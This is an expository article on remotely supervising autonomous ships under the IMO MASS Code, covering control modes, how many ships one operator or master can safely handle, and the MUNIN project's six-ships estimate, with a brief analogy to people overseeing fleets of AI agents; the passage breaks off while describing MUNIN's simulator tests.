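# Remote supervision of many autonomous ships as a model for overseeing fleets of AI agents

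## How ships are supervised from shore

Remote supervisors watch over a ship, and steer it when necessary, from a control room on land. Software on the ship does some of the navigation and tending of machinery that a crew would otherwise do, and the ship may sail with a reduced crew or nobody aboard. Such a vessel is usually called a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Owners want one person on land to supervise several of these ships at once. Whether one person can do so depends on how much work each ship leaves for a human, most of which is the watch that officers keep on any ship at sea.

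### The watch on an ordinary ship

A merchant ship runs day and night, so its officers work in watches, commonly four hours long. The officer on the bridge watch keeps a lookout by eye, ear and radar, checks the ship's position against the planned route, and works out whether approaching vessels will pass too close. The officer also changes course or speed under the international collision regulations (COLREG), answers the radio, and calls the master when a situation looks doubtful. The engineers on the engine watch look after the propulsion, generators and other machinery. They monitor temperatures, pressures and fuel, and repair what they can. Many ships already leave the engine room empty at night and rely on an alarm to wake the duty engineer, so crews were used to supervision by alarm long before anyone proposed crewless ships.

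The time available for a response differs greatly between the two watches. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, give an example of each. An engine temperature that creeps towards a critical value may leave 20 minutes. The bank effect, a sudden force on a hull that passes close to a bank or shallow ground, leaves less than one. From a European research project called AUTOSHIP they take two quantities that turn this into a test. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the time within which somebody must act. The maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, is the longest an operator may take to reach the control station, grasp the situation and be ready to act. Safety requires

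$$T_{MR} \leq T_{DL}.$$

An engineer can get out of bed to answer a temperature alarm, but a navigator has to be at hand already. The test is harder to pass for an operator in charge of several ships, because being busy with one slows the response to the others. The test also explains why the operator-to-vessel ratio, the number of ships assigned to one operator at the same time, means little unless the supervised function is also given. Supervising the engines of ten ships may be less work than supervising the navigation of two.

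### What can move, and who is in charge

Jung and colleagues sort the core work of a ship into voyage planning, cargo operations, navigation, engineering operations, maintenance, and the handling of malfunctions and emergencies. Most of the software has been developed for navigation. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is a voluntary rulebook for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The Code divides navigation into planning the voyage, keeping aware of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. It allows any or all of these tasks to be assigned separately to software or to people on shore.

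A single task can also be split between software and a person. The Code's term "control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Software might plot a radar contact and calculate the passing distance, while a person on land decides whether to turn. Rules require a human to make some decisions. For example, software may draft the voyage plan, but the master must approve it before the ship can use it.

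Manual work is harder to move to shore. Nobody can replace a leaking pump seal from a control room, so an owner has to send people aboard in port or put a temporary repair crew on the ship for a voyage. Mooring, anchoring and firefighting need equipment that can be operated remotely. The Code bars remote operators from any task they cannot carry out safely from shore, and the ship's flag state may require certain tasks to be done on board.

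The IMO defines a MASS broadly, as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". A ship counts as a MASS only if its technology supplements or replaces something the onboard crew would otherwise do to run it, so better automation alone is not enough. A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. A remote operator is a qualified person whom a company employs or engages to operate those functions from a ROC.

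Two further terms, master and Administration, come from ordinary shipping law. *CMOROC Appendix A*, the glossary to a study by Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), describes the master as the officer with the highest authority and responsibility on board. On a MASS with nobody aboard, the master may work from a ROC. Command may pass between masters during a voyage, but exactly one human master is responsible for the ship at any moment. The Administration is the government of the State whose flag the ship flies. It approves the ship, and it or an organisation it recognises issues the certificates.

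### Four modes of control

The word "autonomous" hides large differences in what the person on shore is doing. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization with the number ISO/TS 23860, contains a warning against using the word on its own, without the process, period or conditions it refers to. For the human side the vocabulary has four "operator control modes":

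- Monitoring: the operator observes and does nothing to influence any process the ship depends on. Turning a camera or studying a trend in the engine data still counts as monitoring.
- Strategic control: the operator issues instructions to the whole fleet, which the automation on each ship then applies. The nearest thing on a conventional ship is the master's standing orders.
- Tactical control: the operator influences what the automation concludes. An example is to raise the minimum distance at which the ship may pass others and let the software construct the manoeuvre.
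- Direct control: the operator sets a specific function or parameter, for instance by moving a waypoint or switching a generator to standby.

Sources define "direct control" differently. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, include steering the whole ship remotely, for example through a lock or onto a berth where the automation has reached its limits. ISO's examples are much smaller interventions. The difference affects workload, because moving a waypoint takes a moment, while steering a ship takes all of an operator's attention.

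These modes combine into three broad arrangements. In direct remote control, in Neurohr and colleagues' wide sense of the term, a person on shore determines the ship's movements from moment to moment. In supervision with intervention, software runs the ship while a person monitors it and intervenes through tactical or direct control. The intervention is a handover if the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the human, and a takeover if the human notices the event and takes control.

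Designers choose how many requests and reports reach the supervisor. Jung and colleagues reproduce a scale proposed in a submission to the IMO's safety committee. At its "delegated" level, the system needs the operator's permission before it acts. At the "supervised" level, it acts without permission but reports every decision. At the "autonomous" level, it reports only emergencies and departures from set limits. An operator could probably manage one ship at any of these levels. With six ships, constant requests for permission would leave the operator little time to look at the sea. If the ships reported only exceptions, the operator would depend on the software to recognise them.

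The remaining arrangement is operation without a supervisor. None of ISO's four modes covers it, because each describes something an operator does. ISO also has a separate scale for the degree of human control, and its lowest level, C0, is for tasks that automation handles without needing a human. A single function can reach C0 for part of a voyage, but a whole ship under the MASS Code cannot, because it must always have a human master with the means to intervene.

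### One voyage, several modes

On a short voyage, a hypothetical uncrewed container ship is supervised in different ways at different stages. A remote operator first controls it directly, using cameras and radar to move it away from the quay and out through the harbour entrance. During those minutes, the operator can attend to nothing else.

On the coastal leg, the software takes over the steering and the operator switches to monitoring. Because small boats are nearby, the operator uses tactical control to increase the minimum passing distance from half a nautical mile to one nautical mile. The software works out the necessary course changes, and the operator can still take over if they dislike one of them.

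Further out, where traffic is thinner, the ship follows a strategic instruction the centre has given the whole fleet, such as a fuel-saving speed, and the operator mostly waits for alerts. Open water can still be busy, and Jung and colleagues mention large fishing fleets in heavy traffic as a case where software that handles simple encounters would need human help to interpret the collision rules. Near the destination port, the sequence reverses. Neurohr and colleagues describe a harbour approach in which the automation brings the ship in and the shore operator supports the berthing, either tactically or, if necessary, by controlling individual functions directly.

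The engines could have stayed in monitoring mode throughout the voyage, because a mode applies to a function and a leg of the voyage more than to the whole ship. The MASS Code therefore calls for the owner to set out the procedures and criteria for each change of mode in a document called the concept of operations. Timing makes control rooms hard to staff, since one person might manage five ships on the open sea but be overwhelmed if two of them reached port in the same hour.

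### Why owners want one person to watch several ships

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and sickness. If each uncrewed ship has its own navigator on shore at all hours, the owner therefore needs more than four navigators per ship. On a crewed ship, three officers commonly take turns on watch, and others relieve them when they go on leave. Having one operator on duty for each ship therefore mostly moves this work to shore.

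With $n$ ships per operator, the post needs $4.2/n$ people per ship, which is 2.1 for two ships, 1.4 for three and 0.7 for six. The savings shrink quickly. Going from one ship to two saves 2.1 people per ship, while going from three to six saves only another 0.7. On staffing alone, an owner gains much more from adding the second ship than the sixth, and a high ratio of ships to operators also carries more risk.

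Moving officers ashore one for one would also do nothing to ease the shortage of them. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024), a study in the *Journal of Ocean Technology*, lists the need for skilled people and the cost of conventional operation as the reasons for autonomous shipping. Shore operators come from the same scarce pool. Jung and colleagues found that these operators need nearly all the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires of officers at sea. For a watch officer who wants to work in a ROC, they propose a further 15 weeks of courses and 15 weeks of in-service training.

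Remote operation has benefits even with one operator per ship. A vessel without a crew needs no cabins, galley or crew flights, and fewer people face the dangers of working at sea. These benefits may be enough to justify it for small survey craft. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that the survey company OMS cited reduced exposure of staff offshore as one benefit when it opened a ROC there in September 2026, and that it employs certified master mariners to pilot the vessels. The centre also coordinates several vehicles at once.

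Others in the industry describe the same trend. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the beginning of a transition from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, reports that his company, Ocean Infinity, already has multiple vessels working under one shore centre in coastal surveillance in the Middle East. As an executive of the firm, he has an interest in the model, but he also usefully corrects the idea that these vessels run unattended by explaining that operators monitor them and intervene.

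Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which checks ships against technical standards, observes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. If a human has to stay involved, much of the economics depends on how many ships each person can supervise. Kei also finds that developers have paid too little attention to how people will supervise these systems and intervene in them. A simulation in the *Journal of Ocean Technology* study gives some support to this concern. Shore operators in the simulation did not always make the best decisions in complex waters because they knew too little about the situation.

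### Three questions

Owners, insurers and flag governments first need to know how many ships one person can supervise. The number depends on the waters, the function and the quality of the automation, and the person must be able to supervise that many ships at the busiest moment as well as on average.

A shore operator also depends on a communications link. If the link fails, the operator can no longer monitor or control the ship, and a fault at the shore centre could cut off several ships at once. Each ship therefore needs a fallback state, defined in advance, that it can enter when it can no longer operate within its limits. The right fallback state for a ship in a narrow channel or in another vessel's path is a separate question.

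Remote supervision can also make it harder to determine who is liable for damage. On a conventional ship, the master is aboard and the owner is easy to identify. A remotely supervised ship may have a master in another country, operators employed by a separate company and navigation software from a supplier, and a mistake by any of these parties could contribute to a collision.

People who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input per step, face the same three questions. One person may have many agents working on different tasks, and has to judge how many they can follow closely enough to catch an error in time. An agent may lose contact with that person mid-task, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it should stop, continue or undo what it has done. If an agent deletes a customer's records or sends money to the wrong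 account, the loss may fall on the supervisor, the company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model or the customer.

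## The IMO code and what it asks of a person in charge of several ships

The MASS Code sets no limit on how many ships one person may supervise. An owner proposes a staffing arrangement, the Administration accepts or rejects it, and the Code lists what both must consider. An operator with one ship can meet most of these provisions fairly easily, but a second ship makes several of them much harder to meet. The Code also has no provision on whether one master may command several ships at once.

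### From scoping exercise to voluntary code

IMO began in 2018 with a scoping exercise, a review of its conventions to find the rules that assume a crew on board. The review involved the Maritime Safety Committee, the Legal Committee, and the Facilitation Committee, which deals with the formalities of ships arriving in port. According to IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, the safety committee finished its share in May 2021. Over the following year, all three committees agreed to write a goal-based code, which states the result a ship must achieve and lets the owner choose how to achieve it. They aimed to complete a voluntary version in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028.

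IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* explains that the three reviews had found some of the same urgent problems, so the committees set up a joint working group to deal with them. The group first met in September 2022 and discussed the responsibilities of the master and crew. The safety committee continued to draft the Code and adopted it at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July.

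The adopting resolution only "invites" governments to apply the Code, and its provisions use "should" rather than the "shall" of a treaty. A flag state can make the provisions binding on its own ships. The Code supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and everyone must still comply with that treaty and the collision regulations. It covers cargo ships, and only where the Administration finds compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient. For ships under 500 gross tonnage, which include small survey craft, governments are invited to apply it only "as far as practicable".

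IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code before it makes a mandatory one. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records the decision to hold an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time before it could draft a framework for this phase. Under the road map, the committee would still adopt a mandatory code in 2030, and the code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, and the road map includes a later check on whether the mandatory text is mature enough.

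As of 5 December 2026, the committee had not yet held its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December. The draft instructions for that session include a framework for the experience-building phase, a reporting template and the specifications of a data repository. Until 2032 at the earliest, each flag state decides for itself how many ships a person may supervise.

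### A certificate and a manning document for every ship

Under the Code, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each certificate comes with a record of the centre's limits, and the model form lists the number of control stations and the "human element" as possible entries. The centre also needs a minimum safe manning document for each ship, which sets out the smallest staff that can run the ship safely. Conventional ships already carry such documents.

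If a centre had only separate manning documents, five of them could each call for one navigator on watch, and the same navigator could fill all five places. A centre with several ships therefore also needs a "MASS ROC Master Plan", an overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every Administration that has issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan.

A hypothetical centre with three ships under the Maltese flag and two under the Panamanian would hold five certificates, five manning documents and one plan approved by both countries. If Panama thought five ships too many for one navigator, the owner would have to change the plan or staff the Panamanian ships separately, even if Malta had no objection.

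Under the Code, an Administration setting the minimum staff is to consider degraded operation, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. The staff must also be large enough to avoid fatigue and to respond effectively when systems fail. A centre with ample staff for an average hour could still fall short of this standard if two of its ships are likely to need help at the same time.

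The Code addresses the step from one ship to two. If an Administration has approved a centre's operators to control one ship, "it may be necessary to review the approval assumptions" when a second ship joins. The word "may" leaves room to skip the review. Under a firmer rule next to it, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if a change in systems or assumptions alters the concept of operations. Adding a second ship to the same desk would very likely alter the concept of operations, since that document describes what the operators do. The Administration may still decide how much work the repeat assessment requires.

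The Code covers workload in an annex on the approval process. Early in the design, the owner submits a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' "expected workload" and their "cognitive support", meaning the help that displays and software give them in understanding a situation. The annex gives no method for measuring workload and sets no maximum. One Administration might count the busy minutes in each hour, while another might ask operators in a simulator how strained they felt. The two could reach different ratios for the same centre while both complying with the Code.

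Operators can also have too little to do. Under the Code, watchkeeping duties should "maintain operational attentiveness", and a person who spends a night watching one ship cross an empty sea may lose focus. Supporters of one-to-many supervision can fairly cite this provision, because a second or third quiet ship may give the operator enough work to stay alert. This argument supports assigning a moderate number of ships in quiet waters, but it doesn't address what happens when several of them become busy.

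### Whether a control room counts as a bridge

The choice of whether to apply watchkeeping standards may affect the ratio more than the manning documents do, though it is less conspicuous. Remote operators need qualifications at least as high as the STCW convention requires of seafarers, but the Code provides only that the Administration "may" consider the convention's watchkeeping standards for jobs in a control room. The Administration may also treat the control room as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the rules for a bridge watch apply there too.

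Under those rules, the lookout must be able to give the task full attention and may not take on any other duty that could interfere with it. If a remote operator is the lookout for two ships, each lookout could interfere with the other. An Administration that applied the rule strictly would come close to requiring one operator per ship, at least where a human keeps the lookout. An owner could reply that cameras, radar and software keep the lookout and the operator supervises them. The Code gives this argument some support, since it allows software to carry out the situational awareness function, provided the ship still complies with the collision regulations.

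Before adoption, delegations disagreed about whether control rooms should count as part of the bridge. IMO reports that one delegation argued nobody yet had enough experience of control rooms to decide, and wanted to wait for evidence from the experience-building phase. The working group kept the wording, so each flag state can choose now. The committee also agreed to deal with training and watchkeeping in stages, starting with the Code's general provisions, followed by guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later.

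### Alerts from several ships at one desk

The Code addresses one person watching several ships most directly in its chapter on alerts. A workstation that shows alerts from more than one ship should be able to sort them by ship, and the operator should be able to transfer the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. General rules on alerts further reduce the operator's load. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, and the system should keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. Only the workstation of the operator in charge of a task should prompt for a response, while others may display the alert for information.

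Suppose an operator has three ships and one of them reports a fishing fleet ahead. The operator can pass the other two ships' alerts to a colleague and concentrate on the fishing fleet. For this to work, the colleague must be on duty, have time to spare and know the two ships. Under the Code, operators should have time to establish situational awareness before they take over a watch, and they need familiarisation with each ship assigned to them. Forwarding alerts takes a second, but a proper handover takes longer, and somebody has to be responsible for the ships in the meantime. To use this provision safely, a centre would have to brief the colleague at the start of the watch.

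Under another provision, abnormal situations "concerning more than one MASS" should count as alarms. In IMO's standard for bridge alerts, an alarm calls for immediate attention and action and ranks above a warning or a caution. The clearest case is when the ships' problems share a cause. If a software update makes two ships misread their positions, each error may look minor on its own, but together they point to a fault that could affect the whole fleet.

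It is less clear whether the provision also covers unrelated problems that happen at the same time, such as a warm bearing on one ship and a dirty camera on another. On a broad reading, the operator would get an alarm whenever two ships had small problems in the same hour. A large centre would have alarms all day, contrary to the rule about keeping high-priority alerts to a minimum. The narrower reading, one condition that affects several ships, fits the rest of the chapter better. However, the operator would then get no automatic signal when two unrelated problems add up to too much work for one person.

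The Code is strictest about emergencies. Once an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency ends. An operator who is still watching two other ships is hardly dedicated in the usual sense, so the centre needs a way to transfer those ships and another person available to take them.

### Override

The Code calls for an override at every place from which someone can control navigation, so that a person who disagrees with the navigation software can overrule it. The override should be simple to operate, give the person control immediately, and be independent of the system it overrules. Independence matters when the navigation software has crashed or is behaving erratically, because a stop command that ran through the same software might fail too.

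An operator who has been studying ship A can use an override to take control of ship B in a second and still not know that a ferry is about to cross B's bow. For this reason, the Code also says operators should receive accurate and timely information and be able to check at any moment how well the system is performing.

An operator who supervises several ships from one desk might also override the wrong one. The Code calls for a clear indication of where control of a ship lies, and it bars two locations from controlling the same ship at once. These provisions prevent two people from steering one ship, but they do less to stop one person from commanding the wrong ship. The Code says that alerts should be sorted by ship but has no similar provision for controls. A designer could give each ship its own control panel, or require the operator to enter the ship's name before the system accepts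 a command, although this confirmation step would be hard to reconcile with the demand for immediate control.

### What the master has to do

Each ship has one human master responsible for it, who must have the means to intervene. The master should also receive the ship's alerts, and keeps the same overriding authority as a master on a conventional ship. When command passes to a control room, within one, or between two, the new master should have enough time and resources to become fully familiar with the ship and the control room before taking responsibility.

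If "crew or persons" are on board, the Code says that the master should be physically on board as well. This can disrupt a staffing plan that relies on empty ships. Read literally, the rule would require an owner who sends two technicians along for a night to repair a pump to send a master too. The chapter on search and rescue seems hard to reconcile with this rule. It says that people whom a crewless ship has picked up from the water should have a means of communicating with the control room. Its drafters evidently expected survivors to be aboard without a master, at least for a while, but the manning chapter makes no exception for them.

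Under the same rule, two ships that have people aboard at the same time cannot share a master, because each needs one on board. A master in a control room can therefore be in charge of several ships only while no one is aboard any of them.

### One master for several ships

It is easy to read the rule of one responsible master at a time as if it already settled the matter. The rule limits the number of masters per ship, however, and leaves the number of ships per master open. In symbols, every ship $s$ has exactly one master $m(s,t)$ at time $t$. A rule of one ship per master would need a further condition,

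$$m(s_1,t) \neq m(s_2,t) \quad \text{whenever } s_1 \neq s_2,$$

and the Code contains nothing of the kind. If Captain Lind is the only master of ship A and also the only master of ship B, both ships comply with the provision.

At its second session, in 2023, the joint working group had agreed that a master may be responsible for several ships at the same time "under certain conditions", according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. The group invited the committees to work out those conditions and, according to an IMO news item, also listed them for its own further discussion.

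The group also reached conclusions about the need for a human master, the master's location and the means to intervene, which reappear in the adopted Code, partly in the same words. The Code omits the group's conclusion about several ships and any conditions for sharing a master. This history supports reading the Code as allowing a shared master, because the governments that prepared it accepted the idea in principle and then adopted no ban. But they accepted it only with conditions, so an Administration that approved a shared master without setting any would go further than the joint group did.

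Delegation is a closely related gap. A master with several ships cannot watch them all and has to leave much of the work to others. On a conventional ship, a qualified officer routinely keeps the watch while the master sleeps, and calls the master to the bridge when needed. In May 2026 the committee considered whether the Code needed separate provisions on delegating the master's duties and decided, according to IMO, that it did not "at this stage".

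This routine is also the best argument for sharing a master. Much of a master's work is approving plans, setting standing orders and being available, rather than standing at the helm. A centre could have one master for four ships and still put a separate operator on watch for each ship. Anyone who confuses the ratio of ships to masters with the ratio of ships to operators may reject a fairly cautious arrangement, or approve a risky one because each ship nominally has its own master.

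IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* covers a later session with the master's role on its agenda. Its participants included the International Transport Workers' Federation, which brings together seafarers' unions, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, Elsayed, a captain, regards the role, responsibility and location of the master and crew as a critical safety concern. He calls for adequate crewing as a precaution, even while the ships are experimental. His argument is about crewing in general, but on this approach an owner who wanted a master to take on a second ship would first have to show that it was safe.

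Jobs are also part of the dispute. At the adopting session, the Cook Islands said the Code included too little on the human element and asked how IMO would secure a fair transition for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Fewer masters per fleet would mean fewer of the best-paid posts at sea. This explains why concerns about jobs and safety are often raised together, but it does not make the safety concern any less genuine.

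Another objection is that a master in charge of two ships may have divided loyalties. A master has to put a ship's safety before the owner's convenience, but with two ships may also have to choose between them, for instance when both need the centre's only spare operator, or when one must turn back to help people in distress while the other is approaching a harbour. The Code preserves the master's overriding authority against the company but gives no guidance on how to weigh one ship against another.

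At least some of the conditions that the joint group left open can be inferred from provisions in the Code. All the ships would have to have no one aboard. The master would need to receive alerts from every ship and be able to intervene in each. In an emergency, the master should be free to control the affected ship until the emergency ends, so the centre would need a second master who already knew the other ships and could take command of them at once. An owner would save less than it first appears, because this second master would have to be available at all hours.

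### When two ships call at once

Two provisions on human oversight are hard to satisfy together when an operator supervises more than one ship. Operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the outcome of the task. They should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and assume responsibility. Good design can satisfy both provisions for a single ship by having the software alert the operator early, since the operator is free to respond. But an operator with two ships may be busy with one when the software on the other calls.

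The test from the AUTOSHIP project, that the maximum response time must not exceed the response deadline, can be extended to this case. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the time the operator needs to grasp the situation on each ship and be ready to act, and let $h_A$ be the time it then takes to deal with ship A. If the operator attends to A first, B is safe only if

$$r_A + h_A + r_B \leq T_{DL,B}.$$

If each situation takes two minutes to understand and five to deal with, an operator who starts with A is ready to act on B after nine minutes. That is soon enough if B has a slowly rising engine temperature and a deadline of 20 minutes. If B must turn within six minutes to avoid another vessel, the operator must go to B first and leave A waiting. If both ships have six minutes, the operator will be too late for the second ship in either order, regardless of skill.

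The order in which the operator deals with two ships matters so much that the operator has to know which is more urgent before studying either in detail. The Code partly covers this, since alerts should let people compare their urgency and the software should help rank emergencies. The operator then depends on the software's assessment of its own problems, when it has alerted the operator because it could not handle them.

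How strict the requirement is depends on whether "operators" means each person individually or everyone on duty collectively. If it means each person, every operator must at any moment be able to take over every function of every ship assigned to them. Nobody can steer two ships through two harbour entrances at once, so this reading would allow only one ship per operator wherever direct control might become necessary. If it means the group, the people on duty must between them be able to take over whatever the ships hand back. The collective reading is better supported. The Code provides for workstations that show several ships and for passing alerts between them, which would make little sense if nobody could have two ships. It also treats manning as a matter of having enough people.

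The collective reading still requires a reserve, and a simple calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention for a fraction $p$ of the time, independently of the others. With $n$ ships, the share of time in which two or more need it at once is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

For $p = 0.05$, or 72 minutes of work per ship per day, the work overlaps for about 4 minutes a day with two ships, 10 with three and 47 with six. Going from three ships to six doubles the work but more than quadruples the overlap, because each new ship's work can overlap with that of every ship already in the group.

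The figures are illustrative, and they are optimistic because they assume that calls are independent. A storm, a faulty update or a shared arrival time would cause several calls at once. Even 4 minutes a day matters if a ship is in a narrow channel during one of them.

Owners can handle overlapping demands on an operator in three ways. They can pay for a second operator on standby. They can set the software to call for help 20 minutes from danger instead of six, and accept that many of the calls will be unnecessary. Or they can schedule the ships so that two never enter port together, and have the Administration write that restriction into the centre's record. If there is still nobody who can answer in time, the ship must enter a fallback state on its own. The operator is then "always prepared" only in the sense that the ship can keep itself safe until the operator arrives.

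### A goal or a number

The simplest defence of the Code's approach is that no single limit on ships per person would be right, because the workload depends so much on the function and the waters. A limit strict enough to be safe in the Singapore Strait would be wasteful in mid-ocean. A fixed limit could also become outdated, because automation is improving and IMO amends its rules slowly. Several delegations agreed that the Code should not unintentionally hinder a technology that is still changing. The approach also has a precedent in conventional shipping, where IMO gives flag states principles for safe manning and lets them decide how many officers a particular ship needs.

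Supporters of a fixed number can argue that it is easier to enforce. An inspector in a control room can count the people and the ships, but cannot see whether the workload is acceptable. The owner submits the workload estimate and saves money if it is low. Owners can also choose their flag, so a lenient Administration may attract ships from a strict one. Shared approval of the centre's overall plan reduces this problem when a fleet sails under several flags, but not when the whole fleet has moved to the most lenient flag.

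Expertise is also unevenly spread. IMO reports that delegations at the adopting session pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical staff and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. An Administration needs people who understand both navigation and human performance to judge a workload study, but anyone who can read a chart could apply a rule such as "no more than two ships in coastal waters."

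Experience with conventional manning suggests that a numerical limit can become the norm, a drawback that supporters of such limits tend to overlook. Minimum safe manning levels easily become the normal crew, because the owner has to justify the expense of anything above the minimum. A limit of three ships per operator might similarly become the standard workload, even on nights when two ships would be enough work for one person.

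The two approaches can be combined. A mandatory code could set a low default limit for each function and type of water, and let an owner exceed it after showing in tests that the operators can cope with simultaneous calls. The code could also require, without exception, that an operator who is steering a ship directly have no other ship to watch. Owners would lose little flexibility, since nobody can do both well. For other cases, there is still little evidence for choosing good defaults, so a universal number adopted in 2026 would have been largely a guess.

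Without waiting for 2032, flag states can enter a maximum number of ships per operator in the record that accompanies a centre's certificate, and lower or raise it as results come in. Under the Code, owners should also keep detailed logs of remote operation for at least 30 days, which is long enough to find out how often two ships needed the same person. The drafters of the mandatory code will get little use from those logs unless somebody collects them. The reporting template on the agenda for December would need to include the number of ships per operator, the function supervised, and every time a ship had to wait.

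## The MUNIN project and the estimate of six ships per operator

The estimate that one operator can supervise six ships on the open sea comes from MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a European research project that ran from September 2012 to August 2015 and examined whether a large cargo ship could cross an ocean with nobody aboard. The estimate predates IMO's work on autonomous ships. The researchers assumed the figure of six before they tested it, and their tests did not settle whether one person can manage six ships when two of them need help at once.

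### The ship and the people on shore

MUNIN's final brochure, *Research in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, describes a hypothetical dry bulk carrier, a ship that carries loose cargo, of about 75,000 deadweight tonnes with a speed of 16 knots. Such ships usually sail straight from one port to another and spend a long time in open water. The ship would be without a crew only on this deep-sea part of the voyage. One crew would take it out of port and then leave, and another would board before it arrived, so the estimate of six ships per operator never applied to harbours or congested waters.

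*Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014), a presentation by a research director at one of the partner institutes, lists the staff for each group of 30 ships. Five operators have six ships each, and a relief operator has a workstation for another six. The group also has a supervisor, an engineer and a captain. A whole centre would look after about 100 ships.

The operators monitor their ships and give them general commands, such as a change to the voyage plan. If an operator needs help, the supervisor rearranges the work and calls the engineer or the captain. MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *Final Report Shore Control Centre*, assume that the captain is legally responsible for every ship under the centre's command. To steer a ship remotely, the captain and the operator go to a "situation room" equipped for precise manoeuvres. Someone else, presumably the relief operator, then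 has to watch the operator's other five ships. With one relief operator and one situation room for 30 ships, the centre can steer one ship this way at a time.

The ratio of six ships per person includes only operators. With everyone on duty included, nine people look after 30 ships, or 3.3 ships each. If the centre staffed all nine posts around the clock, at 4.2 people per post, it would employ about 1.3 people per ship. That is nearly twice the 0.7 implied by six ships per operator.

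### Fifty-four flags

Six nautical officers helped the researchers identify 145 items of information that an operator would need about a ship, from the rudder angle to the temperature in the cargo holds. The items were sorted into nine groups. Six ships would produce 870 items, too many for anyone to follow, so the designers summarised each group with one coloured flag. An operator with six ships sees 54 flags. Green means normal, yellow means something needs attention, and red means the situation is critical. The operator can open a group to see the details, and the workstation also has a sea chart, a radar picture and a weather chart.

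*Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017), a student thesis that compares several projects, describes another of MUNIN's screens, which shows the timeline of a voyage. The computer can warn in advance when two planned events conflict. This would help a centre avoid picking up two crews in the same hour, but the warnings would not cover breakdowns, which are unplanned.

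A yellow or red flag appears when a value passes a preset limit and the ship's software cannot correct the problem. If the software misses a problem, all the flags stay green and the operator isn't alerted, so MUNIN also planned regular inspections.

### Ten minutes on each ship

Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, explains that these inspections were the origin of the six. Porathe led the design of MUNIN's control centre. Each operator was to spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" a ship, checking important values, and then move to the next. To visit every ship once an hour, an operator could have

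$$\frac{60}{10}=6 \text{ ships.}$$

The estimate of six ships depends entirely on how long each visit lasts and how often the operator returns to each ship. If the operator returns every hour, five-minute visits would allow twelve ships and fifteen-minute visits only four. Porathe reports no measurements showing that ten minutes is long enough to understand a ship or that an hour is a safe interval.

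Later writers attribute a different routine to *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018), in which the operator spends five minutes on each ship and then watches all six together for 30 minutes. The visits are half as long but the number of ships is the same, which suggests that at least one of the routines was designed to fit six ships.

Ten-minute visits to six ships also fill the entire hour. If one ship needs 20 minutes of unplanned attention, the operator must skip two visits or start every later visit 20 minutes late. Porathe now jokingly recommends five ships and ten minutes for coffee. The advice is sensible because it would give the operator some spare time when a ship needed help.

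The estimate was tentative in the spring of 2014. Rødseth's slides from March list one operator per six vessels under "Assumptions", as do Porathe's April slides, *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (2014). The first simulator tests of the centre did not take place until September.

Another assumption did even more to make six ships look manageable. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, the researchers assumed that the technology was mature and that operators would have to give unplanned help only once per 1,000 hours. If this rate applies to each ship, a desk with six ships gets an unplanned call about every 167 hours, or once a week. Operators also have planned work, because they always have to assist when a crew hands over a ship or takes it back, and when the ship needs to communicate with other vessels or with services on shore.

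### The tests with mariners

The researchers tested the control centre in three rounds of simulations. In the first two, held at Warnemünde in Germany in September 2014 and February 2015, they examined whether an operator could handle a single event on one ship. In one scenario, another vessel failed to give way. In others, an engine part failed, or the team had to bring the ship through a channel to meet its crew.

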